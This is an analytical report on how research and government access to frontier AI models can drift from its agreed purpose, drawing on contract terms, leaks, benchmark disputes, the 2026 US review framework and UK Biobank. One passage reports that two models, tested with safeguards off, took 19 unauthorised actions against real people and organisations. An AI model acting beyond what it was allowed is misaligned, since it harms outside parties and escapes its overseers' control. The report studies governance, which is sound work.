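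The confidentiality clause in the Business Terms adds another purpose limit. Each side may use the other's confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its duties under the contract. This would probably cover unpublished facts about an unreleased model. It doesn't cover anything a researcher develops independently of that information, such as a new training method.

The terms are less clear about how long these duties last. The early-access terms have no end date and don't require anyone to delete outputs. Under the older Business Terms, clauses that by their nature are meant to outlast the contract do so, and the terms give confidentiality as an example. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 instead lists the clauses that survive, and omits both confidentiality and the restrictions on use. A court might still enforce them in some form, but a grantor worried about derivatives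 would want this settled in writing.

The same agreement lets either side transfer the contract to a buyer of its whole business on 30 days' written notice. OpenAI would therefore have no right to approve a change of ownership, although it could still suspend access to an early-access model. OpenAI is stricter about its small research credits. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again.

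The feedback clause could allow purpose drift by OpenAI, the company granting access. OpenAI promises in its Business Terms not to use customers' prompts and outputs to improve its services. But if a tester attaches the same transcript to a bug report, it arguably becomes feedback, which OpenAI may use for anything, including a commercial product. Testers who want their findings used only for safety would have to negotiate that restriction or withhold the findings, which the terms allow.

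OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, also provide beta services "as-is", with no promise that they will stay available, so a researcher could lose access to a model halfway through an experiment. Suspension is a common enough worry that OpenAI's FAQ for research credits includes an entry for people who think the company banned their account because of their research.

### Credits for public models

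OpenAI and Anthropic both give outside researchers free credit that works only on public models. A researcher who spent it on a commercial project would cost the company some money but would get no capabilities that paying customers lack, so a vague purpose limit does little harm here.

Anthropic used to offer something closer to a research-only tier. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* reports that selected safety researchers had access to Claude from 2022, before it went on sale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI's 2026 Safety Fellowship provides a stipend, computing support, API credit and mentors from OpenAI's staff, but no access to internal systems.

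Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers academics credit and higher usage limits for both safety evaluation and capability work, such as "exploring new agentic capabilities required to enhance reasoning and planning". Because Google welcomes both, it has no need to separate them.

All three companies restrict competitive use. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid using the service to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms go further and forbid customers to access Claude "to build a competing product or service" unless Anthropic expressly approves. The phrase "to build" makes this restriction depend on the customer's purpose, which is difficult to prove. A later version of the terms, reproduced by the contract tracker ConductAtlas, also bans reselling.

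Some grants define the permitted purpose by a written proposal instead of a field. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program Terms*, recipients may spend a grant only on the approved project and related activities. A reviewer can compare the work with the approved project, but the word "related" leaves room for the project to change gradually.

### OpenAI's programmes for biology

OpenAI's most detailed access terms are for life science research rather than AI safety work. The company's ordinary safeguards block some biology questions that legitimate scientists need to ask. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its models that answers more fully in dual-use areas, though OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. Anthropic offers comparable exceptions through the cybersecurity and life sciences verification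 programmes mentioned in its *Usage Policy*.

The contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits each customer to the "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" research in its approved application. The permitted kinds of work include vaccine development, diagnostics, teaching and even "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means checking a company or a drug before investing in it. Several duties then keep the purpose under review:

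- The customer must tell OpenAI in writing if anything material in its application changes. Failing to do so is a material breach.
- It must report suspected misuse or any violation of the terms within 24 hours.
- It must name someone to oversee use of the programme and watch for insider threats.
- It must cover third parties' claims that arise from use of its credentials in violation of the terms.

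OpenAI can also suspend access at its sole discretion. The terms for early safety testers include none of the reporting duties. The difference makes sense if the main fear is that someone will design a pathogen, and these clauses would catch purpose drift only as a side effect. Still, a safety programme could copy the duty to report a change in the application, which is a simple way to make grantees notice their own drift.

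OpenAI sets an unusual commercial boundary for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models built for biology. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for frontier biology, each with its own review. Approved organisations may build internal tools on the models but may not put them into customer-facing products or external commercial applications. A drug company can therefore use GPT-Rosalind to find a drug and sell the drug, but it can't sell a service that lets outsiders query the model. Because the rule restricts distribution, an auditor can check it without deciding whether the company is doing research or business, which would be hard to settle because a drug company does both. OpenAI also asks for research with "clear public benefit" in *Request access*, but only when deciding whom to admit.

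### Google DeepMind's terms for downloaded weights

Google DeepMind gives researchers the weights of two specialised scientific models. It can't watch what happens on their computers, so its contracts have to cover much more than OpenAI's.

AlphaGenome predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* restrict it to non-commercial work by non-commercial organisations, with an exception for journalism. Companies may not use it, even for non-commercial research. This rule is crude, but checking whether someone works for a company is much easier than checking what they intend.

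The terms also define derivatives to include any model trained on AlphaGenome's outputs to perform similarly. A university may pass the weights or a fine-tuned version to another non-commercial body, but must include the terms. If Google ends the grant, the user must delete every copy, including derivatives. These clauses cover most of what OpenAI's early-access terms leave out, but they depend on recipients being honest, because Google cannot directly confirm that someone deleted a file.

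Users of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, may share the weights only within their own organisation and may not use its outputs to train similar models. According to Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, every copy of the weights contains an identifier specific to the application for access. Google could probably tell whose copy it was if one appeared on a public website.

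### LLaMA: a research licence and a leak

Meta tried to limit a much more general model to research use. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence and approved applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download a copy.

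Within weeks, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops. A Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest one on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600, to make Alpaca. The team limited Alpaca to academic research, citing Meta's licence and OpenAI's ban on using outputs to build competing models. The team chose to apply Meta's limit to its own derivative, but people who had downloaded the leaked file had never applied to Meta for access or agreed to any terms.

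Meta sent takedown notices, including one over a download tool on GitHub, but these could not bring back the copies already made. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company to ask how it had assessed the risks of the release.

Most of this was a leak rather than purpose drift. If an approved researcher had built a product on LLaMA, that would have been purpose drift, but once the weights were public, such a product was very hard to tell from one built on the leaked copy. The leak therefore weakened the research-only limit even for people who had accepted it.

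In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence, and nobody could use the outputs to improve other large language models. A year later, with Llama 3.1, Meta allowed developers to train other models on the outputs, but any such model they distributed had to have a name beginning with "Llama". Meta no longer restricted its models to research, but it still limited what users could do with them and who could use them without a special licence. The leak may have contributed to this change, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers to use its models.

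### FrontierMath: a verbal promise

In the FrontierMath case, the AI company was the one that received the material. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any company's models on these problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions.

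In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a founder of Mechanize, described the limit on OpenAI as "a verbal agreement" not to train models on the problems. Few people outside the two organisations knew about any of this when OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it only shortly before that announcement. Even then, Epoch didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

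That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in a post that became known as *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Most of the mathematicians who wrote problems had believed their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Besiroglu apologised, and Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

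Besiroglu mentioned in his statement a set of problems, unseen by OpenAI, that would let Epoch check results independently. In its fuller account, Epoch describes the set as still in preparation and says OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody could yet have confirmed it on problems whose answers OpenAI lacked.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and its staff denied using the problems to guide o3's development at all. But the promise was narrow, because a company can keep a benchmark out of training and still use it for validation, which means choosing between versions of a model by their scores. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argued that using the problems this way would hardly speed up OpenAI's progress, because the company could set aside some of its own training problems or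 hire mathematicians to write new ones.

That seems right about progress, but validation can also inflate the score. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 25%, and tests them on 300 problems. The standard error of each score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the company could report nearly 30% for a 25% model. Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. None of this would break a promise about training.

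For the same reason, validation would not have been drift under the limit OpenAI accepted, though it might have annoyed the mathematicians. A commenter on the original post suggested asking OpenAI for a written commitment, since breaking one would carry more legal risk than breaking "some fuzzy verbal agreement". Writing the promise down would also have forced someone to decide whether it covered validation.

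### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). The relevant terms forbid reverse engineering and developing competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

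According to The American Bazaar's summary of WIRED's findings, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry, to measure progress and improve safety. It called Anthropic's decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

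Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but this exception is hard to apply. Suppose OpenAI gives Claude and a draft of GPT-5 the same 500 coding tasks, and Claude does better on 60 of them. This is benchmarking, and it would be normal to publish the two totals. But OpenAI's engineers could also use the list of 60 tasks to decide where to improve GPT-5, and Anthropic can't tell from its servers whether they do. The two companies could therefore describe the same tests differently and both be accurate.

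A clearer rule would separate comparing models from using Claude as a working tool. Anthropic could allow OpenAI to run agreed test sets and publish the scores, but forbid OpenAI's engineers to write production code with Claude. The ban would matter because Anthropic's complaint seems to have been partly about the use of Claude Code for such work.

OpenAI was a commercial customer, so this was not a breach of research-only access. It is still the closest of the four cases to purpose drift, because the access was legitimate and the dispute was over its purpose. Because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, the company could stop further use at once, but OpenAI kept whatever it had learned. The two companies continued to cooperate on safety, and later that month they published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models earlier in the summer.

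### Claude Mythos Preview: people who were never admitted

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under the programme, Project Glasswing, partners were to use the model for defence, finding and fixing weaknesses in important software before attackers could exploit them. The partners included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

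A small group of outsiders was using the model within days. Bloomberg broke the story, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Bloomberg found that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The group reportedly still had access on 23 April.

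This was a failure of access control. Purpose drift requires a user who was granted access for a particular purpose, and Anthropic had never granted these users access for any purpose. No partner is known to have used the model for anything except defence. The contractor's employee is the closest to an exception, since that person presumably had some legitimate access for work and went beyond it, but permission to work in a vendor's system did not include permission to use Mythos.

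Anthropic needed tighter control over its vendors and needed to notice unfamiliar users sooner. Better vetting of partners and a more precise definition of "defensive" would not have kept this group out. The group's apparent restraint doesn't show that the purpose limit worked, because its members had never agreed to that limit.

### Why there are so few known cases

None of the four cases clearly shows someone receiving research-only access to a frontier model and then using it for commercial or capability work. LLaMA and Mythos reached people who had not been granted access. OpenAI may well have kept its promise about FrontierMath, and its dispute with Anthropic arose under an ordinary commercial contract.

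Drift may be more common than these four cases suggest. An anonymous poster, an unhappy contractor and a news organisation brought three of them to light. The dispute with OpenAI was the only one in which the company that had set the limit discovered the use it objected to. All four also left evidence that an outsider could notice, such as a file on the internet or a rival's account, whereas a researcher who remembers a training method and uses it at a new job leaves no such evidence.

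A simple calculation shows how little the absence of cases proves. Let N be the number of grants, d the share in which drift occurs, and q the chance that a given case of drift becomes public. If the grants are independent, the probability that the public hears of no case at all is

(1 − dq)^N

Suppose each of 200 grants has a one-in-ten chance of drift. If half of all drift came to light, the chance of hearing of no cases would be about 1 in 30,000, so silence would be strong evidence that drift was less common than one in ten. If only 5% came to light, the chance would be 37%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of how often drift occurs or how often it comes to light, but a low detection rate seems more realistic for drift through methods and know-how.

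The contracts probably also make cases of drift less likely to become public. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, neither side may make public statements about the relationship without the other's written permission, and most disputes go to private arbitration instead of a court. A company that caught a research partner drifting from its research purpose could end the access quietly, and might prefer to, since the episode would embarrass both.

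Google's lawyers seem to have anticipated that breaches might be discovered late. The AlphaGenome terms state that a breach may take time to become apparent in scientific research, and they allow legal claims for at least two years after the injured party learned, or should have learned, of the breach. Courts would have to decide whether this provision holds up, and it helps only if Google eventually discovers the breach. AI companies could make the public record more informative by publishing each year how many research grants they made, how many they reviewed for purpose, and how many they ended as a result.

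## Access granted or used by governments

Some governments get access to frontier models to test them for dangers. As grantees, they could drift by using a model, or what they learned from it, for intelligence, military or purchasing purposes. Some governments also decide who else may use a model before its general release. In this role they act more like grantors, and a security measure may turn into a commercial favour. In 2026 the United States took on both roles.

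### Test access in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its access to models depends on agreements with the companies, because it isn't a regulator and cannot require them to provide it. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), and said the institute would study criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community.

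The institute's testers can use models in configurations unavailable to the public. In July 2026 they gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off key safeguards against hacking. The two models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). This was a containment failure rather than purpose drift, because the institute was still using the models for testing. But an intelligence agency would want roughly the same thing, a capable model with its hacking safeguards off, to break into foreign computers.

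The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to "receive access to major new models" before and after their release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI early access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

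Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, which Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* sums up as "AISI becomes CAISI". He also changed its mandate, telling the centre to lead unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, to compare American AI with that of adversaries, and to coordinate with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some of this predated the change, as the institute had set up a taskforce on national security testing in November 2024. Its members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American government systems.

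Anthropic and OpenAI had granted access to a safety institute that was later also expected to promote American industry. This change in the grantee organisation is not drift in itself, and the companies were free to stop cooperating. But test results can serve more than one purpose. When CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI was ahead.

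### What keeps test access to testing

Neither government appears to have published a rule that stops its institute from passing what it learns to intelligence agencies, the military or the officials who buy software. The agreements with the companies may contain such a rule, but they are mostly private. General law covers only part of the problem. A US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, but an agency can put a model to a new use without disclosing anything.

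Procurement is a less alarming case. The British department that houses the institute has also signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their models in public services. An AI company that hopes for government contracts has a reason to be generous with test access, and officials may learn things from the tests that affect what they buy. This could be good, since a government shouldn't buy a model it knows leaks data. But the company may not have agreed to this use, and a company that expected it might show the testers less.

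The closest thing to a public purpose limit in the United States is the word "use" in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the government's early access to models must be subject to appropriate "use, and nondisclosure requirements", along with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It leaves those requirements to a framework that the administration has kept secret. It also gives nobody a right to enforce against the government in court, so a company that wanted to hold an agency to a purpose would need a separate contract.

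The order also promotes operational use of the same kind of model by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get "covered frontier models" for cyber defence, where appropriate. A presidential memorandum issued three days later directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as the Congressional Research Service explains. Officials have confirmed that Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, will use Mythos and other closed models to find such flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

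An agency that can openly obtain a model for its own use has less reason to misuse its test access. But the same people can still end up with both kinds of access. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, and the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

The results of a test may be harder to control than the model. Suppose a government tester asks a model to look for flaws in a common router and it finds one that nobody knew about. Reporting the flaw to the manufacturer fits the purpose of the test, but keeping it secret to break into a foreign network doesn't. The US government makes such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh the public's security against the flaw's value for intelligence. The AI company whose model found the flaw does not take part in this process.

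### The European Commission's power to evaluate

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested are not enough to tell whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

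Article 78 binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including the appointed experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This combination of a purpose limit and a deletion duty is more than OpenAI asks of its early-access researchers.

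Article 78 of the EU AI Act still has gaps. Deleting files does not erase what an expert remembers. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to keep it confidential. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to govern what a member state's armed forces do with a model obtained by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, too recently to show whether Article 78 works in practice.

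### From voluntary review to a list of trusted partners

The American government became involved in choosing users because it was alarmed about hacking. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 convinced many officials that the next models could threaten important computer networks. In May Trump called off the signing of a draft order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

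The order Trump signed in June cut this to 30 days and, like the draft, kept the process voluntary. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", judged by a classified test of its cyber abilities
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
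- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early "to promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order still gives the government a say in who gets early access and on what terms, but sets no criteria for choosing partners.

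In mid-June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it was worried about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic had released the models days earlier and had pitched Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos. It had about 90 minutes' notice of the ban and no workable way to sort users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone (Quartz, 2026).

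On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to a "small group of trusted partners". The administration had approved all of the roughly 20 partners, and OpenAI did not name them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Hours later, according to AP (2026), Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Mythos 5.

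CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, with OpenAI's technical staff on hand in Washington, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the administration, but a White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted". A week later CNBC reported that the government was also dictating who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the companies' own programmes for restricted cyber models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed.

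It is unclear how voluntary this was. The official was right that the order creates no duty to ask permission. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best models off the market, and a company in that position may treat a request much like a requirement.

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even those companies rely partly on memory. *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), also from Axios, describes some of the contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a risk to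 national security, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. The logs would help an investigator find out who opened the model, but not their purpose.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. By then, companies were competing for a place on the trusted-partner list without knowing how the administration chose its members, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public criteria. Neither the framework nor the criteria appear to have been published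 by early December.

### Did early access become a commercial advantage?

The administration has a serious reason for unequal access. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs banks and hospitals, those institutions should get to use it before criminals do, which is only possible if some people get access first. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI as the aims. The case for keeping the cyber benchmark classified is also plausible, since a published test could show attackers what the government considers dangerous and let developers train for it.

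Critics object mainly to the secrecy and to who benefits from it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as writing, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) recounts the September letter's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

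The possible winners are not all the same companies, and most of them also pay something:

| Group | Possible advantage | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners | Use of a model before their competitors | Their terms may allow only security work |
| AI companies that saw the framework | They can plan launches around the rules | Delayed sales and officials' questions about their models |
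| Developers of closed models | Customers may prefer a model the government has reviewed | Up to 30 days of review |
| Developers of open-weight models | No review | They may look less trustworthy, and many don't know the rules |

GPT-5.6 Sol went to about 20 trusted partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July, which gave the partners a 13-day head start. A bank could use that time to find and fix security holes in its systems. A software company could also use it to write its next product with a better model than its competitors had. That would be purpose drift if the company got Sol only for security work, but just a benefit of early access if its terms set no purpose. The order's phrase "secure innovation" is broad enough to cover much ordinary product development.

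The government also seemed to treat the AI companies themselves unevenly. On 22 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI updated a restricted model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found it unclear why OpenAI could go ahead, and neither OpenAI nor the White House replied to its questions. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, had reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and said he found no risks beyond those of other public models.

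This is weak evidence of favouritism. Two models with similar scores on one test can have very different safeguards, and the government's stated worry about Anthropic was a jailbreak. Within days OpenAI had to limit its own new model too. But the administration's relations with Anthropic were already bad, and without published criteria outsiders can't check whether that affected its decision.

Early access probably had some commercial value to the companies that got it, but no public evidence shows that officials chose them for that reason. The administration could answer much of the criticism without revealing anything dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Applicants could then learn, for example, that running a regional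 power grid counts, without learning how well a model must hack before the NSA considers it covered. The Federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money because their contracts restrict other work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

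An AI company that supplies a government may want to impose its own purpose limit. Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

The Pentagon was a customer that wanted the model for military work, so the dispute was not about research access. It is still useful evidence on whether a supplier can restrict a state's use of a model to a particular purpose, because Anthropic had a product the government wanted and much more bargaining power than a small group of safety researchers would have.

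Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a designation under another law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

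Structured access relies on the developer keeping control of the model, but the appeals court's majority treated much the same kind of control as a reason to distrust the supplier. The military understandably doesn't want a contractor to be able to switch off its software during a battle. But if a state accepts only models that the supplier cannot influence, the supplier has to rely on a promise from the state, which this government would not give.

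The California ruling gives suppliers narrower protection. It suggests that the government may not punish a company for speaking up about use limits, but it does not require the government to accept those limits or stop it from buying from someone else. Both cases were about the designation, so neither settles what would happen if an agency signed a use limit and then broke it. A supplier would be in a stronger position then than Anthropic was, although it might struggle to detect a breach on a classified network.

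### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Congress may give the government much deeper access. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The draft is probably the proposal that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

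An evaluator working inside an AI company could learn far more than one given a model for 30 days. They might see failed experiments, training methods and product plans, and could notice a danger long before there was a finished model to test. They would also learn more that could be used for purposes other than evaluation. They might tell the Pentagon about a promising hacking technique, advise another department on which company to buy from, or leave for a competitor after two years.

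A purpose limit would have to cover both such evaluators and the agencies that employ them. Congress could borrow the EU's rules on necessary data and deletion, and ban passing findings to military, intelligence or procurement officials except to warn of a serious danger. The exception would need careful wording, because a model that is good at hacking is both a danger worth reporting and a tool the recipient may want.

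## What biobanks show about purpose limits

Medical researchers have worked under purpose limits for much longer than AI researchers have. A biobank keeps biological samples and health data that scientists can apply to use. Outsiders can do valuable work with this material, but the biobank depends on them to keep to the purpose they gave, much as an AI company depends on the users in its early-access programme.

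UK Biobank, a British charity, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since. In April 2026 it learned that someone was offering the volunteers' data for sale on a Chinese website. Its investigation produced an unusually detailed account of how a research-only rule works and how it fails.

### How UK Biobank grants access

UK Biobank (2026) describes the process in the report of the oversight committee that investigated the sale:

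1. *Consent.* Volunteers agreed that researchers anywhere, in universities or in companies, could use their data for health-related research in the public interest. They don't approve individual projects.
2. *Application.* An institution must have a record of health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Its researchers go through background checks. They describe the project, the data they need and any new data they will produce.
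3. *Decision.* UK Biobank's scientists and outside ethicists review the application, and a data access committee led by the charity's board oversees approvals. It can ask an ethics committee or a panel of participants for advice.
4. *Agreement.* The institution signs a contract, usually for three years, whose terms it can't negotiate. It may use the data only for the approved research, may not sell it or pass it on, and must delete it at the end.
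5. *Reporting.* Every year the institution confirms who has access and that it is complying. It must also publish its findings and return its results so that other researchers can use them.
6. *Sanctions.* An institution that fails to report loses access, and UK Biobank can ban one that commits a serious breach.

At the reporting stage, UK Biobank compares a project's publications and patents with the approved application, and asks for an explanation if they don't match. It also checks whether the authors include the researchers registered on the project. This is a sensible way to audit a purpose, because a reviewer can read a paper without guessing anyone's motives. But it works only for uses that researchers make public. A team that published the approved study and quietly used the same data to build a product would probably pass.

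The limit has also become looser. At first, researchers got specific data to answer a question chosen in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, the access committee began to allow exploratory projects, which search a broad dataset for patterns. Such projects can be very good science, but their purpose is so broad that few uses of the data would fall outside it.

UK Biobank acknowledges that some researchers use the data for something other than their approved project. Sometimes the new use is still health research in the public interest, and the researchers could presumably have got permission by asking. In other cases it isn't health research at all, or the contract forbids it even though it is considered legitimate research where the researchers work. This is purpose drift in the strict sense, and no AI company appears to have published a similar admission. UK Biobank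 gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

### A limit that ignores who profits

UK Biobank's rule restricts the purpose of the research but not who profits from it. A drug company can sell a drug it found using the data. A rule against commercial use would be easier to enforce, but it would shut out the companies that turn findings into treatments.

It is difficult to decide what the public interest covers. UK Biobank says that findings should benefit the health and wellbeing of society and should not cause harm, for example by perpetuating stereotypes. It said this while disputing a Guardian report about a group that claimed to have its data. The definition excludes some research because of its likely effects, even if the methods are sound and nobody profits.

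In November 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had several times given access to its data to firms that serve the insurance industry, for projects that included tools to predict a person's risk of chronic disease. Years earlier, before recruitment began, UK Biobank's website had assured the public that insurers would not get even anonymised data. UK Biobank replied that volunteers had received newer information when they enrolled, and that this allowed private companies to do health-related research, but the newer information did not mention insurers.

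UK Biobank can reasonably argue that the consent form allowed these uses, because predicting disease is health-related and an insurer that knows its customers' risks might pay for prevention. But the insurer might also raise their premiums, and a volunteer who remembered UK Biobank's earlier public assurance that it would refuse such uses had good reason to feel misled. If the insurance firms kept to their approved projects, any drift came from UK Biobank, the grantor, when it approved them.

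After the coverage, 31 of the study's half a million participants withdrew. The low number is weak evidence that the rest approved, since many may not have heard about the dispute or may have disliked the decision but stayed.

An AI company could adopt a similar rule, which might let a start-up use a research-only tier to build a safety monitor and later sell it. This would avoid an awkward distinction between non-profits and businesses that do the same work. But someone would have to decide whether each project served the public, and the meaning of "AI safety" is at least as open to dispute as that of "health".

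### Data posted along with code

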